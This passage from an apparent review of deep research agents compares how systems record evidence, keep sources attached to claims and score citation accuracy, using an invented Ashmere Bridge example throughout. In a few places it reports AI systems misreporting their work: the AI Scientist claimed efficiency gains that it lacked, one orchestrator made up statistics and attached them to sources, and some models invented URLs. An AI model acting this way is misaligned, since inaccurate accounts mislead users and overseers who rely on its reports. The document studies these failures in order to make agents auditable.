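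The planner receives the list on its next turn. A contradiction may show that the plan rests on a false assumption. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent plans to research firm X's partnerships and capital structure as if X were independent, then learns that firm Y bought X in late 2024. The planner can propose a correction that rewrites the planned questions to ask about X's role within Y and keeps the finding about the purchase.

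A correction like this can't erase what the agent has already learned. Under a rule that Zhao and colleagues call "Immutable Past", a concept's findings can only grow:

if fₜ is not empty, then fₜ₊₁ ⊇ fₜ

Here fₜ stands for the concept's findings at step t. The planner may add concepts, change the questions between them or remove a concept that has no findings, but it can't remove one that has some. The one exception is an item the agent has listed that turns out not to be worth researching, such as a stray name. The planner can delete that item and the findings filed under it, but the quotations behind those findings stay in a separate store.

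The rule that findings can only grow seems to conflict with the list of contradictions. Zhao and colleagues write that the "kept" field records which claim survives in the active findings, which implies that the other claim is removed. They don't explain how the graph manager reconciles this with the rule. Either way, the contradiction entry preserves both claims, so the agent keeps a record of the disagreement.

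The planner can overlook a finding that the agent has stored. At the end of the run on government investment, the planner listed the gaps that it thought no further search could fill. One was the share of revenue from coal at which NBIM excludes a company, because the planner considered NBIM's exclusion rules "qualitative, not quantitative". But the finished report gives a threshold of 30% of revenue from thermal coal and cites NBIM's guidelines for it. The agent had found and stored the figure during the follow-up search. The planner may have missed it because it reads summaries of the findings, and only the writer sees the quotations.

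### One contradicted claim in both designs

The invented Ashmere Bridge example shows how the two designs would treat the same conflict. The newspaper page gives 1931 as the opening year, the heritage page gives 1932, and the agent hasn't yet opened the archive page that settles which year is correct.

In Argus, each year would become a claim. The newspaper page would support 1931 and contradict 1932, and the heritage page would do the reverse. The Navigator would probably label both claims contradicted and send a Searcher to find a more authoritative source. Once the Searcher returned the archive page, the Navigator would add one link supporting 1932 and another contradicting 1931. It could then label 1932 supported and leave 1931 contradicted.

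The newspaper's links would stay in the graph, so anyone checking the answer could see which page disagreed, though it would be harder to see why. The completion of the building work in 1931 could be a third claim, but a link can only mean support or contradiction, so it couldn't show that this claim explains the newspaper's mistake.

VeriTrace might have one concept, the Ashmere Bridge, with the opening year and main span length as core criteria. After the agent read the newspaper page, it would have an answer for the opening year, and the concept would be partial. The heritage page would then supply the span and a conflicting year. The graph manager would add 1931 and 1932 to the list of contradictions and choose one, perhaps 1932 because a heritage society seems more authoritative on the subject. With both core criteria answered, the concept would become known.

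At this point, nothing would force the agent to open the archive page. Both pages are relevant, and if both seem credible, their scores lead to the exploit strategy rather than verify. The choice of strategy depends on the quality of the pages, and two good pages can disagree. The planner would see the contradiction and could order another search to check it, but no other question depends on the year the bridge opened, so there would be no plan to correct. The agent would give the right year if the graph manager had preferred the heritage society, and the wrong one if it had preferred the newspaper.

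The difference partly reflects what each system is for. The test questions for Argus mostly have one correct answer, so a single wrong fact can make the answer wrong, and an extra search is worth running. A long report contains far more facts. VeriTrace collected 594 pieces of evidence in its run on government investment, and investigating every disagreement among them would take many searches. It makes sense to give priority to contradictions that would change the rest of the research, as long as the report doesn't present the others as settled.

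### Records that store evidence without judging claims

*WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) links a bank of evidence to the report's outline. A model takes quotations and data from each useful page and stores them with an identifier. It also writes a short summary, and the planning agent reads only that. As this agent searches, it revises the outline and lists the relevant identifiers under each section. A second agent then writes one section at a time. It retrieves only the evidence listed for that section and clears it from its context before starting the next. On DeepResearch Bench, the planning agent saved an average of 112 pages and 67,000 tokens of evidence per report.

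WebWeaver has no labels for claims. If the planning agent listed both Ashmere pages under one section, the writer would see them together and could notice the disagreement. If it listed them under different sections, the writer could notice it only by comparing the new page with what it had already written. Zhao and colleagues also object that an outline can look complete while the agent still lacks answers to particular questions, because WebWeaver doesn't track which questions remain unanswered.

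*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, an older agent for searching scientific papers. It splits papers into passages and selects the 30 closest in meaning to the question. A language model summarizes each passage and scores its relevance out of 10. The agent stores the highest-ranked summaries and uses the top 5 or 15 to write its answer, depending on the settings. The score measures only how useful a passage is for answering the question, so a study that finds a treatment effective and another that finds it useless could both score 10.

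Skarlinski and colleagues built a separate system, ContraCrow, to judge claims. It uses PaperQA2 to search for evidence against a claim and then gives a score from 0 to 10, in which 5 means a lack of evidence and 8 or more means a contradiction. Experts checked 50 claims with a score of 8 and 50 with a score of 9 or 10, and agreed with ContraCrow on 70% of the claims in each group, so the higher scores weren't more reliable. This is a small test of one system, but it suggests that a finer scale isn't necessarily more informative than a simple label.

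*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) uses a "structured world model" to coordinate agents that analyse data and search scientific papers. In each cycle, it runs up to ten tasks, adds summaries of the results to the world model and uses the updated model to choose the next tasks. An average run includes about 200 tasks and 1,500 papers. Each statement in the final reports cites a paper or a notebook containing the code behind the analysis. The paper's description of the architecture explains what the world model does but doesn't list its fields or any labels for claims.

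A traceable statement could still be wrong. Scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found that 85.5% of those based on data analysis were accurate, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted or combined results were. Mitchener and colleagues write that no automated method can reliably judge whether such claims are accurate, new and important.

NVIDIA's AI-Q, a blueprint that companies can adapt to build research agents, mainly keeps track of the work. Its documentation, *Deep Researcher Agent*, lists nine fields in the agent's state: messages, data sources, user information, tool information, to-do items, files, the status of subagents, the plan agreed with the user and the user's uploaded documents. None of them records whether a claim is supported, contradicted or uncertain. The agent could write such notes in a file, but the design doesn't require it to. AI-Q also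 logs the sources that its search tools return and removes any citation that doesn't match one. This check can catch an invented source, but not a real page that fails to support the sentence citing it.

### The designs compared

| Design | Unit stored | Status labels | Who assigns them | Does it keep contradictions? | What the final writer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST | Claims with their sources | Trusted, untrusted, uncertain | Context condenser | Yes, with a written reason | The record and any steps since the last update |
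| Argus | Evidence and claims, with links between them | Supported, contradicted, unverified | Navigator | Yes, as links | The question and a summary of the graph |
| VeriTrace | Findings grouped by concept | Unknown, partial, known (for concepts, not claims) | Graph manager | Yes, in a list that gives the preferred claim | The points planned for a section, their quotations and some earlier text |
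| WebWeaver | Quotations and data | None | – | No separate record | The outline, the section's evidence and earlier sections |
| PaperQA2 | Summaries of passages | None, only a relevance score | – | No separate record | The highest-ranked summaries |
| Kosmos | Summaries of completed tasks | None described | – | Not described | Not described in detail |
| AI-Q | Messages, to-do items and files | None | – | No field for them | The research findings and its own draft |

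A label helps a report's reader only if it affects what the writer does. In QUEST and Argus, the model that writes the answer receives the labels and can leave out a doubtful claim or express the doubt. VeriTrace's writer doesn't receive the list of contradictions. It works from a plan for each section, in which a separate planner has chosen the points to make and attached two to five pieces of evidence to each. A disagreement between sources therefore reaches the report only if the planner makes it one of the points or happens to attach quotations from both sides.

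## How does a source stay attached to a claim until the final report?

Labels and sources only help if the writer receives them. Agents attach sources to sentences in three main ways. Some write the answer first and add citations afterwards, some save exact quotations for the writer to cite, and some turn their sources into claims and write from those.

### Adding citations to a finished draft

The simplest method is to write the answer and then look for a page that supports each sentence. This works with any writer, because the writer doesn't have to keep track of sources.

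A citation added after a sentence is written may not show where the sentence came from. Suppose an agent writes that the Ashmere Bridge opened in 1932, using a date from the model's training data, and then finds the heritage society's page. The page supports the claim, but the date didn't come from it. If no page supports the sentence, a model instructed to supply a citation may cite a page that only covers the same subject.

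Some systems check and repair their drafts. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes one that writes up computer experiments. After drafting, the system compares function names, parameter values and file paths with the project's files, and scientific claims with the results and the source papers. This audit produces a score from 0 to 100 and a prioritized list of problems. The system then makes repairs until the score passes a threshold or it reaches its limit on rounds. A single score makes it easy to decide when to stop, but a report could pass with one badly supported claim if the rest was good.

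Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested several ways to repair citations in drafts from a 4-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop. The agent dropped claims that their cited sources didn't support, rewrote them, or attached them to other sources. Each repair raised the share of cited claims with support by a similar amount. But the repaired briefs cited fewer of the sources they should have, and no repair beat the original draft on a measure that combined the two. Chaganti had predicted this, reasoning that a repair comes too late, after the draft has lost its connection to the evidence.

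### Passing exact quotations to the writer

VeriTrace, which files its findings by concept, keeps a separate store of evidence for the writer. Each time its reader model extracts a finding from a page, the system adds a record with six parts:

(m, vₘ, wₘ, ℓₘ, srcₘ, taskₘ)

| Part | What it holds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| m | An identifier | 41 |
| vₘ | An exact quotation from the page | "The main span measures 210 metres." |
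| wₘ | The reader model's summary of the finding | The main span is 210 metres long. |
| ℓₘ | The criterion that the finding addresses | Length of the main span |
| srcₘ | The page's address | Heritage page |
| taskₘ | The search that found the page | Search 3 |

No model edits the record after that. The graph manager may merge and reorganise the findings, but the quotation and its address don't change.

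The search number connects the store to the graph. When a search turns up something useful about a concept, the system lists that search under the concept. To write about the concept, it collects every record from the listed searches. A quotation about the bridge's architect can therefore reach the right section even if the agent found it while looking up the bridge's span.

The weak point is the step just before writing, when the section planner chooses records from an index that contains only identifiers and criteria. The newspaper's record and the heritage society's record would both appear under "opening year", and the index would not show that one gives 1931 and the other 1932. The planner also reads the findings in the graph, which may help it choose. The writer sees the quotations only after the planner has decided what point to make.

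The writer can also claim more than an intact quotation supports. Zhao and colleagues report citation accuracy of 68% and 73% on DeepResearch Bench for two versions of VeriTrace, compared with 78% for WebWeaver. WebWeaver also stores quotations but ran on a different model, so these figures don't show which store is better. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that VeriTrace can't fully prevent citations from drifting from their sources.

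### How much of a source the writer needs to see

Chaganti's main experiment measured how the amount of source text affects citations. It used 63 machine-learning and language-technology papers from 2025. Each paper's title and abstract became a research question, and the papers it cited, about 18 on average, counted as the correct sources. The agent had to write a cited brief from a fixed collection of 1,062 documents that included all the correct sources.

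Chaganti gave the model the correct papers in half the runs, and in the other half it had to use what its own search retrieved. The model saw between 400 and 1,500 characters of each source, or very roughly 70 to 250 words. A separate model judged whether each cited source supported its claim. Chaganti also calculated a combined score, which is the share of cited claims that their sources supported, multiplied by the share of the correct papers that the brief cited.

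| Characters per source | Claims supported, correct papers | Claims supported, retrieved papers | Combined score, correct papers | Combined score, retrieved papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 37% | 45% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 800 | 51% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 1,200 | 52% | 57% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Showing the model more text improved its citations, with most of the gain coming from the first 400 extra characters. At 1,500 characters, it supported its claims equally well with either set of papers. A second judge confirmed the improvement, but its scores for the two sets were only roughly equal. The combined score for retrieved papers stayed low because the brief cited only about 40% of the correct papers, regardless of how much of each paper the model saw. Only a better search could have found the rest.

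Even in the best result, at 1,500 characters, about 42% of the cited claims lacked support, and in every run more than half the sentences had no citation. A larger model might need less help. More text may also do harm past some point, since Chaganti cites an earlier study, WebCiteS, in which replacing selected snippets with full pages made citations worse. Chaganti cut each source off at a fixed length, whereas VeriTrace's reader model picks out the relevant sentences, so a short, well-chosen quotation might work as well as a much longer extract.

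### Drafting from claims that carry their sources

In many systems, one model writes notes on several pages and another turns the notes into a report. If the notes end with a list of five addresses, the second model has to guess which address belongs to which fact. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) deals with this through a rule in the note-taker's prompt. When a note draws on more than one page, the model must end each sentence or clause that uses a fact with a marker giving the source page's position in the list.

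Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, builds the whole writing stage around such links. Wu's system, ClaimWriter, takes over after an agent has finished searching and works in three steps:

1. It extracts facts from the sources.
2. It makes an outline based on the user's question and assigns the facts to its sections.
3. It drafts each section from a set of claims linked to their sources.

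For a report on the Ashmere Bridge, the first step might extract the span from the heritage page and the opening date from the archive page. The second might assign the span to the design section and the date to the history section. The writer of the history section would then start with the claim that the bridge opened on 14 May 1932, already linked to the archive page. It wouldn't have to recall or look up the source later, and it would be less likely to omit the date because the outline already included it.

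Wu developed an audit called ClaimProbe to measure the effect. It breaks a report into separate claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures hallucination, misattribution, citation hygiene and recall, meaning how many of the necessary facts the report includes. Hallucination and misattribution call for different remedies. If a report gives the correct span but cites the newspaper, which never mentions it, the claim is sound and only the citation needs fixing.

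Judges commonly grade reports against rubrics, which are lists of criteria. Wu found that strong research systems could omit key evidence and misattribute claims while their rubric scores stayed stable, so a developer who relied on those scores might not notice that the citations had become worse.

Wu then replaced only the report writer in three existing research systems with ClaimWriter. The share of claims that were hallucinated fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and the share of necessary facts included in the reports rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. The overall quality of the reports stayed about the same.

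Since the searching stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the writing. The original writers had evidence available that they left out or misused, so more searching would not have fixed those failures. ClaimProbe compares the reports with the retrieved evidence, so it is a weaker test of whether they were true. Repeating the comparison with an audit from another group would also be useful, since Wu designed both the writer and the test.

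Links between claims and sources are also useful when a finished report needs revising. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that deep research agents do not reliably revise reports over several rounds. A model that rewrites a whole report to correct one date may change something else by mistake. ClaimWriter can limit its revisions to the parts that a changed source affects. In Wu's tests, it carried changed facts into the revised report more often than any other update method and was more cost-effective.

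Some consequences of a change could still be hard to catch. If the archive corrected the opening date to 1934, the sentence giving the date would be easy to find. A sentence calling Ashmere the first bridge in the county might also be wrong, but a system that follows links would find it only if it had linked that claim to the date.

### Where the link breaks

A wrong citation in a finished report doesn't show which part of the system caused it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare each agent's output with the material that agent received. They tested NVIDIA's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which ranked first, second and third among open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026.

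All three divide the work similarly. Searchers extract or summarise text from web pages, researchers write notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes one chapter at a time, and AI-Q has a planner that writes the outline.

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 questions and sampled up to 10 sentences per agent for each question. They discarded sentences that needed no citation, and a model judge, GPT-5 mini, checked the rest in stages. It first looked for passages in the agent's input that supported the sentence. If it found enough support, it removed the passages without citations and checked whether the others still supported the sentence. Finally, it kept only the passages whose sources the sentence itself cited, and checked again. The first check a sentence failed determined its type of error.

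The invented example below shows the four types. An orchestrator has received three notes about a bridge: its main span is 210 metres (from a heritage page), it opened in May 1932 (from an archive page), and it carries a tramway (no source).

| Type of error | Sentence in the report | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The bridge opened in June 1932 (archive page). | No note gives June. |
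| Uncited input reliance | The bridge carries a tramway (heritage page). | The note had no source. |
| Uncited output | The main span is 210 metres. | The writer dropped the citation. |
| Insufficient citations | The bridge opened in May 1932 and has a main span of 210 metres (archive page). | The writer kept only one of two citations. |

The judge assumes that an agent's input is correct, so it doesn't penalize an orchestrator for accurately repeating a researcher's mistake. Exact extracts don't need their own citation. The judge checks only whether the page supports them, since taking text out of context can change its meaning.

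These are the shares of outputs with a mistake:

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, exact extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The summaries differ so much partly because the searchers have different jobs. In MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, a searcher summarises one page at a time. In AI-Q, it combines all the pages that a query returned. MS-Agent's searcher runs on GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in that system, and still made a mistake in fewer than 1% of its sentences. Links between claims and sources seem to break mainly when a model has to combine several sources and keep track of which fact came from which.

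The strength of the model also seems to matter. TrajectoryKit uses a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for every job, and 95% of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly made up precise statistics and attached them to sources that didn't contain them. Yet its reports scored about as high on quality as MS-Agent's, which fits Wu's finding that quality scores can miss citation problems. Hirsch and colleagues note that the link to model strength is only an observed pattern. To isolate the model's effect, they would need to run the same system with the same model in every role, which they leave to future work.

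They also traced faulty sentences in the final reports back to the agent that caused them. The orchestrator caused 84.7% of these errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, about 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations and the rest were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, 99% involved citations, and the finished report sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a web page, which readers can't follow even if the sentence is true.

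The orchestrator's share may overstate its role because the trace works backwards from the final report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the trace attributes the error only to the orchestrator. It reaches earlier agents only when the later ones made no mistakes, as in one pattern where a searcher made up a claim and the researcher and orchestrator both passed it on faithfully.

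Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two small changes to AI-Q. The first replaced the researchers' notes with exact extracts from the pages they cited. The second added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt not to use uncited information. On 50 questions, each change raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 65% to about 70%, without reducing report quality. These figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the true gain could be quite different from 5 points. Still, the result for the extracts somewhat supports VeriTrace's approach of giving the writer exact quotations.

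Graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the judge agreed with their final labels on only 76%. The judge's mistakes can't explain a gap as large as the one between a 3.8% error rate for one agent and 70.8% for another, but they may account for smaller differences between agents.

### Finding the mistake in a long run

Tracing a sentence back works only if someone already knows it is faulty. Another approach is to audit the whole run for the step where it went wrong. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) identifies the spread of early hallucinations through a run as a main cause of failure.

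*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) compares DRIFT, a system that audits a run by following its claims, with the obvious method of giving a model the agent's full history and asking it to mark the errors. In DRIFT, a module called the Claim Keeper tracks the claims, a second module checks their support, and a third traces how they depend on one another. If the agent assumed early on that a local firm designed the Ashmere Bridge and then spent ten searches on that firm, the third module could connect the wasted searches to that assumption.

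DRIFT located errors better than the single reading did for runs of every length. Both methods did worse on longer runs, where DRIFT's advantage was especially clear because a single reading is more likely to miss an early error or one spread over several steps. Each module improved the results as it was added, and tracking the claims helped most. An agent that kept a good evidence record would already have done part of this tracking for its auditor.

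### What it costs a reader to check

A chain of links from page to sentence could be complete and still take too long to follow. Rasheed and colleagues argue that agents should meet a standard they call claim-level auditability, under which every key claim leads to the specific evidence for it. By their definition, an agent is auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them:

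E(verify) ≪ E(generate)

The reviewers may use only the agent's output, its structured record of evidence and the cited sources. If they have to rerun experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from logs, the agent fails.

Their main example of failure is the AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. It reported that it had made training more efficient, although its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. It had treated higher accuracy as evidence of efficiency. Independent evaluators needed hours with the code and logs to work out what had happened.

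Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures, and illustrate the first three with a report that makes three claims from four sources:

| Measure | Definition | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to their sources | 0.33 (1 of 3 claims) |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim | 0.25 (1 of 4 citations) |
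| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses | 0 (0 of 2 conflicts) |
| Audit effort | Average minutes that an expert needs to verify a claim | – |

Audit effort is the hardest to measure, because it requires timing experts as they check claims. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as a quick substitute. The count could mislead, since a citation to a 300-page report has a very short path but may take an afternoon to check. A saved quotation would help far more, as long as the final report shows it.

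The annotators who tested Hirsch and colleagues' judge took about 10 minutes per sentence, even with training and all the agent's input in front of them. At that rate, a report with 100 claims would take almost 17 hours to check. Their task was harder than a reader's because they had to search all of that input and choose among six labels. But even at two minutes per claim, the same report would take more than three hours, and few readers would check all of it.

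Rasheed and colleagues argue that better models won't make this record-keeping unnecessary, because a reader needs to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is correct. They also reject the objection that evidence graphs cost too much, since checking by hand can cost more than generating the report, while software can check a link in a graph within milliseconds. This is a good argument for automating routine checks, such as whether every claim has a source. Deciding whether the source supports the claim is harder, and Hirsch and colleagues' judge agreed with their annotators 76% of the time.

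Rasheed and colleagues also want agents to validate claims while they write and to block any that fail. Chaganti's repairs suggest that this has a drawback, at least for a small model. Dropping unsupported claims made the remaining citations more reliable, but the brief then drew on fewer of the right sources.

Making citations easier to check helps only the readers who check them. For everyone else, a citation may just make a claim look more trustworthy. Onweller and colleagues found that more than 94% of leading models' links worked, but only 39% to 77% of their citations supported the claim. A reader who opens a few working links could therefore trust the answer too much. An experiment could test this by giving people the same answers with sound citations, faulty ones or none, and measuring how much they trust each answer and how many of its errors they find.

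## How often do cited sources support what research agents write?

Published figures for the citation accuracy of research agents range from under 40% to over 90%. Some of that range reflects real differences between agents, but much of it comes from what each study counts.

### Four measures of the same report

Suppose an agent writes a short report on the invented Ashmere Bridge, with ten claims:

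| Claim | Cited page | Page opens? | Page supports the claim? | Claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The main span is 210 metres. | Heritage page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The bridge opened in May 1932. | Archive page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Builders finished it in November 1931. | Archive page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. It cost £80,000. | Newspaper page | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. It carries a tramway. | Heritage page | Yes | No | Yes |
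| 6. It crosses the River Ash. | None | – | – | Yes |
| 7. It has two towers. | None | – | – | Yes |
| 8. It is the longest bridge in the county. | None | – | – | No |
| 9. Engineers strengthened it in 1954. | None | – | – | No |
| 10. Lorries can't use it. | None | – | – | No |

The report gets a perfect score on one common measure and only half marks on another:

| Measure | Definition | Score |
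|---|---|---|
| Working links | Share of citations whose link opens | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Citation accuracy | Share of cited claims that their cited sources support | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Citation coverage | Share of all claims that have a citation | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Factual accuracy | Share of all claims, cited or not, that are true | 6 of 10 (60%) |

An agent can raise its citation accuracy by citing less. If it deleted the tramway citation, its accuracy would rise to 100% and its coverage would fall to 40%, but the claims themselves would stay the same. Only the first three claims are both true and supported by their cited page.

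Results also depend on whether a study scores claims or whole answers. If each claim in a ten-claim answer independently had a 90% chance of being supported, only about 35% of such answers would be fully supported. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025) scored both, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). They found that between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models weren't fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

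### Do the cited pages exist?

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked the links that ten models and agents gave in response to DeepResearch Bench's questions. When a link failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed the address as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. These are five of the ten results:

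| System | Links that failed | Links with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |

One of the two deep research agents invented addresses almost four times as often as the other, so long searches don't seem to be the only cause. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect its design. None of GPT-4o's failed links had an archived copy, which suggests that it was making up some addresses instead of copying them from search results.

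The archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative, but such errors would make them too high.

They also collected 168,021 links from three newer models' answers to ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% of the links failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.0% failed in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where a missing source could do more harm.

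Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a tool called urlhealth, which tests a link and checks the archive, and let three models use it to replace their own bad links. On 435 ExpertQA questions, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates exclude the 10% to 20% of links whose status the tool couldn't determine, often because a site blocked it or required payment. About 11% of a sample of those links were dead, so the true rates after correction may be closer to 1% to 3%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

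Newer models seem to invent sources less often. Onweller and colleagues found one failed link among 2,159 from GPT-5.4. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven agents each ran the same search for papers on how a heart protein binds calcium five times. Five of the agents (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral 3.5 and Edison QA3) invented no references.

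Even with real references, the results were incomplete and inaccurate. Opus 4.8 found more of the papers on the experts' list than any other agent, but the share it found ranged from 37% to 74% between runs. It was also the most accurate at extracting measurements from the papers, at 39.9%. Its accuracy may be low partly because it never found some of the papers.

### Does the cited page support the claim?

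When Du and colleagues introduced DeepResearch Bench in 2025, they measured citation accuracy and the number of effective citations, meaning those that support their claims. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% across systems, according to Rao and colleagues. Onweller and colleagues later tested 14 models on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, with much lower results:

| Model | Runs that produced a cited report | Relevant page | Page supports the claim |
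|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
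| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The drop since 2025 doesn't show that agents got worse, because the models, questions and grading all changed. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so those sentences could count as failures even if the citation was only for the last one. Within their study, though, newer models weren't reliably better. Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

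A finding by van Dort and Heuss (2026) may explain why relevant pages so often fail to support the claims that cite them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that they examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved text and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, tested commercial products through their public websites, with results as of 27 August 2025. They asked 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts, then scored the answers on eight measures:

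| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Answers to debate questions that don't give both sides |
| Overconfident answer | One-sided answers written with the highest level of confidence |
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that help answer the question |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that the answer never cites |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports |
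| Source necessity | Share of listed sources needed to cover all the supported statements |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement |
| Citation thoroughness | Share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes |

To calculate the citation measures, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compare two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix, C, has a 1 wherever the statement cites the source. The support matrix, S, has a 1 wherever the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it. Multiplying the grids cell by cell leaves a 1 only for correct citations:

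citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS

This table combines both grids for three claims about the Ashmere Bridge:

| Statement | Heritage page | Archive page | Newspaper page |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main span is 210 metres. | Cited, supports | Supports | – |
| The bridge opened in May 1932. | – | Cited, supports | – |
| It carries a tramway. | Cited | – | Supports |

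Two of the answer's three citations are correct, so its citation accuracy is 67%. Four correct citations were possible, so its thoroughness is 50%. Every statement has a supporting source, because the newspaper mentions the tramway, but a reader who followed the link to the heritage page would find no mention of it there.

The deep research products varied widely:

| Product | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
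|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

You.com's citations were fairly accurate, but about three quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. Measuring only citation accuracy would not have revealed this.

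Some of the numbers may be unreliable. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Perplexity's scores seem consistent only if most of its correct citations were for statements the judge considered irrelevant. GPT-5 scored exactly 87.5% on three measures (relevant statements, source necessity and thoroughness) and 12.5% on unsupported statements, which could be a coincidence or an error in the table.

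*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, tests whether an answer cites the right documents. Its 100 tasks come from real requests to Perplexity's research agent, and 26 experts helped write the grading criteria. Each task has about 39 criteria, of which roughly 20 cover factual accuracy and 5 cover citations, mainly to primary sources.

| System | Citation quality | Factual accuracy | Presentation |
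|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 64.6% | 67.9% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 56.2% | 57.9% | 73.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research (December 2025) | 51.5% | 54.9% | 87.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 45.8% | 51.4% | 63.2% |

Perplexity's product came first on the company's own benchmark, but the tasks came from requests where Perplexity's users had seemed unhappy with the answer, which may have put the product at a disadvantage. All four systems scored higher for presentation than for facts or citations.

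### Does more searching improve citations?

Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to different numbers of tool calls, then measured how often the cited pages supported the claims:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
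| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

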